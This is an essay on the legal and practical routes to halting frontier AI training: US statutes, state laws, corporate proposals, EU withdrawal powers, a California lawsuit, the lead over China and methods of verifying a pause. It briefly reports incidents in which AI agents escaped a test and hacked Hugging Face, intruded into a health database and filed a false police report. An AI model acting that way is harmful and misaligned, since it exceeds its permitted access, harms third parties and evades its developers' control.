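Unlike a voluntary industry body, a public authority can stop a company that never agreed to stop. But it needs a law to act under, and Congress has never passed one that clearly lets an official halt a frontier training run. American states mostly require companies to publish and report information. The EU can take a model off its market. In California, four non-profits are asking a court to freeze frontier development.

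### A public order from start to finish

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX went through every stage that an order to stop an AI model would have to. A federal statute already let the FAA act at once in an emergency. Satellite tracking and wreckage suggested the two crashes had a common cause, and on 13 March 2019 the agency forbade US airlines to fly the aircraft. An airline that disagreed could ask a federal appeals court to overturn the order. In November 2020 the FAA withdrew the order and listed what airlines had to do before flying the MAX again.

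An AI order would first run into trouble over legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War was unlawful without authority from Congress. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not claim any such authority. It sets up a voluntary framework for early government access to models and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing them.

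Even the voluntary scheme was scaled back before Trump signed the order. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30 days.

The order does not change the government's other powers, so officials could still use export controls, as they did with Anthropic. But export law governs who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in the United States.

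A new statute would also have to define what triggers a pause. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes an earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that included emergency powers against "imminent AI threats". Such a broad phrase lets officials respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also gives them room to act on a pretext. A list of specific dangers would leave less room for pretexts but could prevent officials from responding to a danger that isn't on it.

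The agency then needs evidence that will survive a court challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so officials have to record what they relied on and why. The classified benchmark in the June order would make the decision harder to defend. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but the company cannot properly answer a test result it has not seen. The agency would also need a right to the developer's logs before it issued its order, because the logs would be the evidence for it.

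The order must specify which activity has to stop. A ban only on release would still let the company use the model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its models attacked Hugging Face.

If a court suspends the order during an appeal, the developer may finish the training run before the ruling. If the order stays in force, a company that eventually wins will have lost months for nothing. Congress could settle this in the statute, but it would need to write clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance, and a moratorium on frontier AI would probably count as one. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

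An order against one model can be fairly simple to lift, because the developer can fix the fault and repeat the test the model failed. A moratorium on all frontier AI development would instead need an end date or a vote to lift it.

### Four instruments compared

| Instrument | What officials have to know | What it can stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which companies the law covers, and whether their reports are complete | Nothing directly | In force in California and the EU; New York's law starts in January 2027 |
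| Testing with power to block | How to measure a danger and how much of it is unacceptable | One model's release, or also its training and internal use if the law goes that far | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; proposals only in the US |
| Waiting period before a stronger model helps build the next | When training ended, how much stronger the model is, and what the company uses it for | One use of one model, for a fixed time | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version; Amodei proposes a legal one |
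| Full moratorium | Where to set the limit, who is exceeding it, and when to end it | All training above the limit | No government has ordered one |

Stricter regulation does not necessarily require more knowledge. A regulator that tests models and can block them needs expert judgement about every new one. A moratorium with one limit and one end date is stricter but requires only a few large decisions, though a mistake in any of them delays every developer.

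Disclosure doesn't stop anything by itself, but it supplies evidence for the other three. It also helps people outside government. The non-profits that sued the AI companies in November based much of their complaint on the companies' statements, including Anthropic's stock market filing.

The waiting period is the newest of the four and the least familiar. A developer that has trained a better model would have to hold off using it for AI research, but its researchers could carry on with the previous one. As a simple approximation:

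delay to the next model = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2) = 10 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. The delay is therefore short while AI speeds up research only modestly, and it grows as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

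*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes the same point with a more detailed forecasting model. In its forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would bring an extra year or two. A wait might still be worthwhile if testers used the time to find a dangerous model before it started work on its successor, a benefit that the length of the delay doesn't measure.

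It would be hard to enforce because a company could improve its old model in many small steps and argue that none of them produced a significantly stronger one. Officials or embedded evaluators would also have to see which model each research team was using.

### Amodei's proposals of June and November

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he did not ask for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cites Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, partly so that legislators could learn what to regulate.

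By June 2026 he thought they had learned enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published with the essay, says the company's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser. This is a good argument for rules about hacking, where people can check what a model has found, but a weaker one for rules about loss of control, which is much harder to test.

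Amodei modelled his June plan on the FAA. Government or government-authorised private testers would examine each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

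The comparison with aviation is only partly accurate. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA certifies its design, so the manufacturer has to show that the design is safe. Amodei would require every frontier developer to undergo testing, but the government could not block anything until it found an unacceptable risk. This would leave developers with less to prove and the agency with more, even though it has few tests it can trust.

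Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, whatever they trained, which partly answers Sacks's complaint about the compute threshold. Anthropic also proposed fines that are linked to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

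The November essay went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei now wants legislation to contain:

1. A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use.
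3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, such as the waiting period.
5. Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training is the largest change from the June plan, which dealt with releases. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

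Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". But a government that can stop a company's training run on safety grounds can order that company to pause, and it could stop all the leading models if they crossed the same threshold without better safeguards. He has proposed most of the legal powers needed for a moratorium while opposing their general use. Ng could reasonably say that later officials may use these powers more freely than Amodei intends.

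### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. The blueprint would require the US testing centre to examine the most capable models before their public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision review for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

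The law's effect would then depend on how many evaluation teams the centre had. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, which makes 30 a year, and each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. Two teams could complete about 17 evaluations a year, so 13 models would go on sale without a finished evaluation. If unevaluated models had to wait instead, the queue would grow by about 13 models a year, and the government would have imposed a slowdown that nobody had voted for. Four teams could evaluate all 30 models and avoid both problems. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

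Most of what the blueprint relies on does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The blueprint's rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the term "severe risk", but the blueprint does not define it. Definitions can take years to settle. For example, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

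The blueprint also assumes a supply of qualified private auditors, which the government would have to help create. Khan questions whether creating that supply is worth the effort. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to inspect themselves, but there are only about five frontier labs, so officials could examine them directly. A bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the centre, about ten times what it received in 2026.

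The developers would also help write the tests. Whoever defines the measure of self-improvement largely decides which models count as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standards. The review's remedy is to let companies contribute but leave the final wording to the public body, which would publish its methods for others to check.

OpenAI has a respectable reason for refusing to let the centre block a model, which is to prevent any single official from deciding what the public may use. But liability after the event is little help with a catastrophe. Deutscher reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A regulator that can only make recommendations could not enforce that requirement.

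### California, New York and the dispute over preemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they assessed those risks when they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident threatens someone's life. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every half hour or less.

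New York's RAISE Act is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had also blocked stricter rules in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

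As a result, neither state has given an official a clear power to stop a frontier model. Together, the two states could probably pressure the industry more than most countries can, because they have so many AI companies and customers, but they have used that influence to obtain information.

A state that wanted to go further would face a constitutional problem. An article in Lawfare points out that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a state rule about training changes the product for the whole country. The Supreme Court has long limited how far states may regulate commerce beyond their borders. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states had to change their practices. The article argues that the reasoning in that case does not carry over to AI. There is also a practical problem, because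 if California banned only training within its borders, companies could use data centres in another state.

Preemption would let federal law override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. But a president cannot cancel a state law without Congress or a judge.

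OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main requirements of the state laws nationally and then preempt state rules on the same frontier risks. This would spare companies from following many sets of rules. Khan warns that Congress can preempt the state laws in a day, whereas the federal tests and auditors would take years to build. In the meantime, the country could have less regulation than before.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would leave the states' powers untouched until Congress had passed a strong law and put it into effect, which would avoid a gap between state and federal rules.

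In an opinion article, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes making preemption conditional on how companies manage risk. The federal testing centre would identify the industry's best practice for each kind of risk, and a model that met that standard would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. The standard would rise as companies improved, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But companies would be judged only against each other, so the least bad would still be protected even if none of them could control their models.

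### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also have preempted some state laws.

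Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The draft gives the government a new power, but when Congress spells out the conditions for using a power, courts may conclude that officials cannot avoid those conditions by interpreting an older law more broadly.

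The word "imminent" would have excluded most of what supporters of a pause worry about. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A model that greatly speeds up AI research may not injure anyone itself, even if one of its successors does. The draft might have stopped a model that was about to help someone release a virus, but it probably could not have started a pause.

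Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks this misses the point, because a first draft tends to set the terms for later bargaining. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to change the draft. The principles that Amodei published six weeks later were much tougher and did not limit the government to acting on imminent harm. Critics may have influenced him, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

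### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU has the most complete legal route for stopping a general-purpose model, at least after release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that ignores the request. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

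The European Commission can learn of a possible danger through its own inspections or from a scientific panel of independent experts. It may then hold talks with the model's provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding instead of removing the model. The Commission must let the provider respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

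The Act is vague about when the Commission may go as far as ordering a withdrawal. The Commission can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". This broad wording lets officials respond to unfamiliar dangers, but also leaves companies much room to dispute an order.

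Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models that were on the European market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models must comply from their first day on sale.

Withdrawing a model from the European market also has a limited effect on development. Europeans would lose access to the model, but an American company could keep using it at home to train the next one. The lost revenue might persuade the company to slow down, but this is weaker control than an order to stop training.

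### Asking a court to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

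The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face, then lists later incidents in which, according to the plaintiffs, AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

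The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that breaks another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says they allege five unlawful practices, among them recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No statute bans either by name, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including their computer systems.

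The non-profits first have to show that they may sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. This argument has a fair chance, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

Winning a freeze looks much harder. The hacking incidents are the strongest part of the case, since they have identifiable victims and unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. But a judge could issue a narrower order in response, such as a ban on running agents without proper isolation. To stop all new models, the judge would have to weigh a disputed chance of catastrophe against the benefits of AI. Californian courts sometimes decline to apply this law when a case would require settling complicated economic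 policy, and the companies will probably ask the court to decline here. The premise that governments know too little applies at least as strongly to a judge, who has no laboratory and hears mainly from experts hired by the two sides.

Courts have halted work on a technology without deciding whether it was dangerous. In 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, stopped University of California scientists from spraying genetically modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost, because the NIH had approved the experiment without a proper environmental review. An appeals court upheld the ban on that experiment but lifted a wider ban on approving other experiments, and the field tests went ahead in 1987. The environmental law in that case applies to federal agencies, so a judge could not use it in the same way to stop a private developer that needs no federal approval.

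If the plaintiffs did win, an injunction would bind the company's training wherever it took place, because injunctions apply to the defendant and not to a place. Like a statute, it would also ease the antitrust problem. But it would not bind developers that nobody had sued.

In September, subscribers sued four AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, and in November the non-profits sued the same four and Meta for refusing to stop. According to Bot Mutiny, by 13 November no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims and no defendant had filed a response.

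### What officials might do with the power

A government that can block a model might use that power to reward allies or punish critics. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) in early 2026 makes this a practical concern.

The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or to label it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. When Anthropic refused at the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department applied the label.

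Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably been punishing the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different statute.

A customer may stop buying from a supplier it dislikes, and the department had a reasonable argument for deciding how to use its own tools. The label went further by putting pressure on other companies that did business with the department. An official with power over model releases would have far more leverage, because they could delay a company's most important product while asking for something unrelated to safety.

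But the government did all this without a pause law, using powers that nobody had designed for the purpose. Denying officials a formal power to stop models would therefore not have protected Anthropic. A statute that set out grounds, procedures and appeals for a pause might protect a company better than old laws that officials can stretch, but only if Congress also limited those older powers.

Judicial review is the most familiar safeguard. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin ruled within a month, which is fast for a court. But even a month's wrongful block could do real harm in a field where, by Lotz's account, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". The two courts also split, so a company cannot count on quick protection.

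Expiry dates help if someone other than the official who issued the order must renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents routinely do. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. An order to stop an AI model might expire after 60 days unless a court or Congress approved an extension.

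The trigger in Anthropic's leaked draft lists three dangers and requires imminent mass harm. Such a narrow trigger makes it harder to invent a reason for an order, but it also leaves little room for precaution. In June, Amodei wanted to limit the power to the four risks he had named, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In November, he asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive judgements.

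A general rule also protects against political misuse, because an official who has to stop every training run above the same limit cannot single out one company for its politics. A moratorium is safer in this respect than a power to approve models one at a time, though officials could still choose a limit that caught a particular developer. A panel with members from both parties would be harder for one official to misuse, but slower to act in an emergency.

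### What the incoming Congress can and cannot pass

The administration prefers to leave safety to the companies, as it did in the White House accord. The June executive order says the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But Swenson notes that Trump has said he is open to more guardrails.

The case for light rules is better than the administration's slogans make it sound. Legislators can tighten a light rule once they know more, whereas an approval system tends to last, as the 1962 drug law has. Amodei held back from binding rules in 2023 for much the same reason. Disclosure also gives officials practice at reading safety reports before anyone asks them to stop something. But Congress may not have time to tighten the rules, and it has still not made California's disclosure requirements federal law.

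Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Without the president's agreement, they can hold hearings, demand documents from companies and question officials about the testing centre. They could use these powers to gather information, but not to stop a model.

To become law, a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone is present. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration "will veto anything enacted" and that a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

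Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that the president badly wants or that most members will defend against a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto within days. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and money for the testing centre could plausibly pass this way, because they impose modest costs and several states and companies already accept similar measures.

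A federal power to block models would be harder to pass, even though Anthropic supports it, because it would create the kind of mandatory approval that the June order disclaims. A full moratorium seems unachievable while Trump is president, unless an accident far worse than those of 2026 changes many Republican votes. Congress could still prepare for that possibility by writing the authority, appeal process and expiry date into law, and requiring a further vote before anyone could use the authority.

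## Development abroad and international oversight

Even if Congress let an official stop frontier training in the United States, that official would have no authority over DeepSeek in Hangzhou or Moonshot AI in Beijing. President Trump relied on this problem, called leakage, when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said the United States was leading China on AI and "I want to keep it that way".

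The argument has four steps:

1. A country can stop only the developers that its laws and exports reach.
2. Developers elsewhere keep training.
3. They catch up with the developers that paused, and then overtake them.
4. The country that paused loses its influence over how safely others build the most capable AI.

US law and export controls cover most frontier AI development. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made almost all of the top ten models in an early December ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A company that moved abroad to escape an American pause would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the US government controls their export. Relocation is therefore a smaller problem than foreign rivals that never paused development.

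How much of its lead a country loses by pausing depends on how quickly its rivals advance during the pause. A six-month pause would use up all of a six-month lead if a rival kept its usual pace, but only half of it if the rival advanced at half that pace. The leading country can slow rivals by withholding chips or access to its models.

Overtaking is harder than catching up, though people who make the argument tend to treat the two as one step. A follower can copy methods and train on the outputs of existing models until it catches up, but after that it has to make its own discoveries and pay for the failed experiments.

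The claim about influence is the weakest part. The EU has no leading AI developer, yet it can order a model off its market. The United States would still control the most advanced chips during a pause, and its researchers could still publish ways of making models safer. But none of this would do much to restrain a Chinese laboratory working for its own government. Amodei warned in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, which is why he wants to slow down without giving up the American lead.

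### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates of the AI gap between the US and China vary widely. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, Qi reported that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% lower than the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

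A change in the tests probably explains more of the difference than a sudden American advance. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi, who runs an AI business in China, thinks the gap already existed but the older tests failed to measure it.

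Estimates in months are more useful for planning a pause. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Parekh relays a report that DeepSeek's researchers estimated the gap in October at three to six months. They thought it could widen to nine months if American companies completely stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models. The researchers had no obvious reason to overstate the American lead in an internal discussion.

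An American pause of six months would therefore use up most or all of the lead if Chinese developers kept their usual speed, but a two-month pause would not. Slowing to half speed for six months would shorten the lead by three months, the same as a complete stop for three months.

Whether Chinese developers could keep their usual speed depends partly on how they have been catching up. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit more efficient methods. Even if American companies make copying harder, their rivals will still know how to train models cheaply.

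### Computing capacity and export controls

The gap in computing capacity is much larger than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the chips inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

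They concluded that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, Horinger would need about a year to complete 10^27 operations, the amount used to train today's leading models. Given the uncertainty in the capacity estimate, it could take from seven months to more than two years. Colossus 2 would need less than four weeks.

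Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a chip from sitting idle. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the country's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US. Cheap power makes inefficient chips easier to run, but China would still be short of chips. If it gathered a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output in one place, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations in a little over four months, or longer if Huawei's less mature software wasted more of the chips' capacity. The chip shortage limits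 how many such runs and experiments Chinese developers can carry out, but it would not stop a determined government from training one frontier model.

Chinese developers have also used American chips outside China. In November the US Commerce Department restricted much of this use with a rule on remote access. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs export controls, says the rule will prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A data centre now needs a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

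Parekh writes that Moonshot had depended on foreign data centres for most of its access to Nvidia chips, and that these data centres were vital in training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. If the new rule and the crackdown on distillation widened the American lead from four months to nine, the United States could pause for five months and still have its original four-month lead. Export controls therefore make it possible to slow down, though probably for months rather than years.

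That room could disappear quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those sales would have given China more computing power than three years of Huawei's output at its current rate.

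The export controls also complicate an international pause, because they push Chinese developers toward domestic chips, which are harder for foreign inspectors to count. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells and to whom, but inspectors have no such records for Huawei. But the controls also give Washington something to offer, because it could relax them for a country that accepted inspections. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which would leave American negotiators without their most attractive concession.

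### Beijing's response and the incident hotline

According to TechRadar, China described the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and "serve no one's interests".

The charge was partly fair. Amodei's plan would keep China short of chips and seek an agreement with it from a position of strength. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to preserve an American lead. But Guo complained about confrontation and did not say that China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms, so his reply is weak evidence about what China would do if the United States offered one.

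Within two weeks, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington at the end of September, the two governments set up something much smaller: a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) adds that Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

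Neither China nor the US explained how the channel would work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that before the summit, officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

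Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Beijing would have to take the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

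The hotline does not limit AI development or allow either country to carry out inspections. The American and Soviet governments opened theirs in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

### How outsiders could check a pause

A pause on large training runs is easier to check than most rules about software because the runs need so much equipment. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. With their servers and cooling, these use around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of verifying an international agreement on AI, from satellites to interviews with developers' staff. The main ones have different blind spots:

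| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in factory, sales and customs records | Large purchases, and registered chips that have gone missing | Smuggled chips, and chips from factories closed to inspectors |
| Locating chips remotely | A registered chip that has moved to another country | What the chip is doing, and any chip without the feature |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large sites, and whether they are running | Small or disguised sites, and the difference between training and serving customers |
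| Inspecting data centres | How many chips there are, how they are connected and what their logs contain | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
| Reporting training runs | The plans of honest developers, which inspectors can compare with other records | Runs that a developer conceals |

Locating a chip remotely relies on the speed of light. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and gets the answer within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key.

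The Horinger study shows what satellites can and can't detect. Cottier and Bye noticed that one group of buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, and could tell from blurred colours that some fans were turning. But their upper estimate of the site's capacity is almost four times the lower one, and they could not see what any chip was computing. Nationwide estimates vary even more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count comes to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

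On-site inspectors could learn much more. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun a short part of the training to check that it produced the same fingerprint. A developer could not easily fake a record of harmless training that matched the fingerprint.

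Inspectors would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered H100s and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine the logs of 100 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those is:

1 − (1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 95%

The calculation works only for registered chips. Inspectors could sample thousands of them and still miss a secret data centre, so an accurate count of chips matters more than better ways of reading their logs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless sellers have to check who their customers are, the US government can't even know how China uses the American computing power it already has.

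Governments would also have to protect commercial and military secrets, since an inspector who can read a chip's logs might learn how a model works. One way to do this is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which an inspector could verify by checking the cables, without seeing the model. The limit would hinder the training of large models, which takes constant communication among thousands of chips, while still allowing a small group of chips to serve customers by itself. But a developer could still improve a model through reinforcement learning, which needs less communication than ordinary training because much of the work consists of separate attempts at a task.

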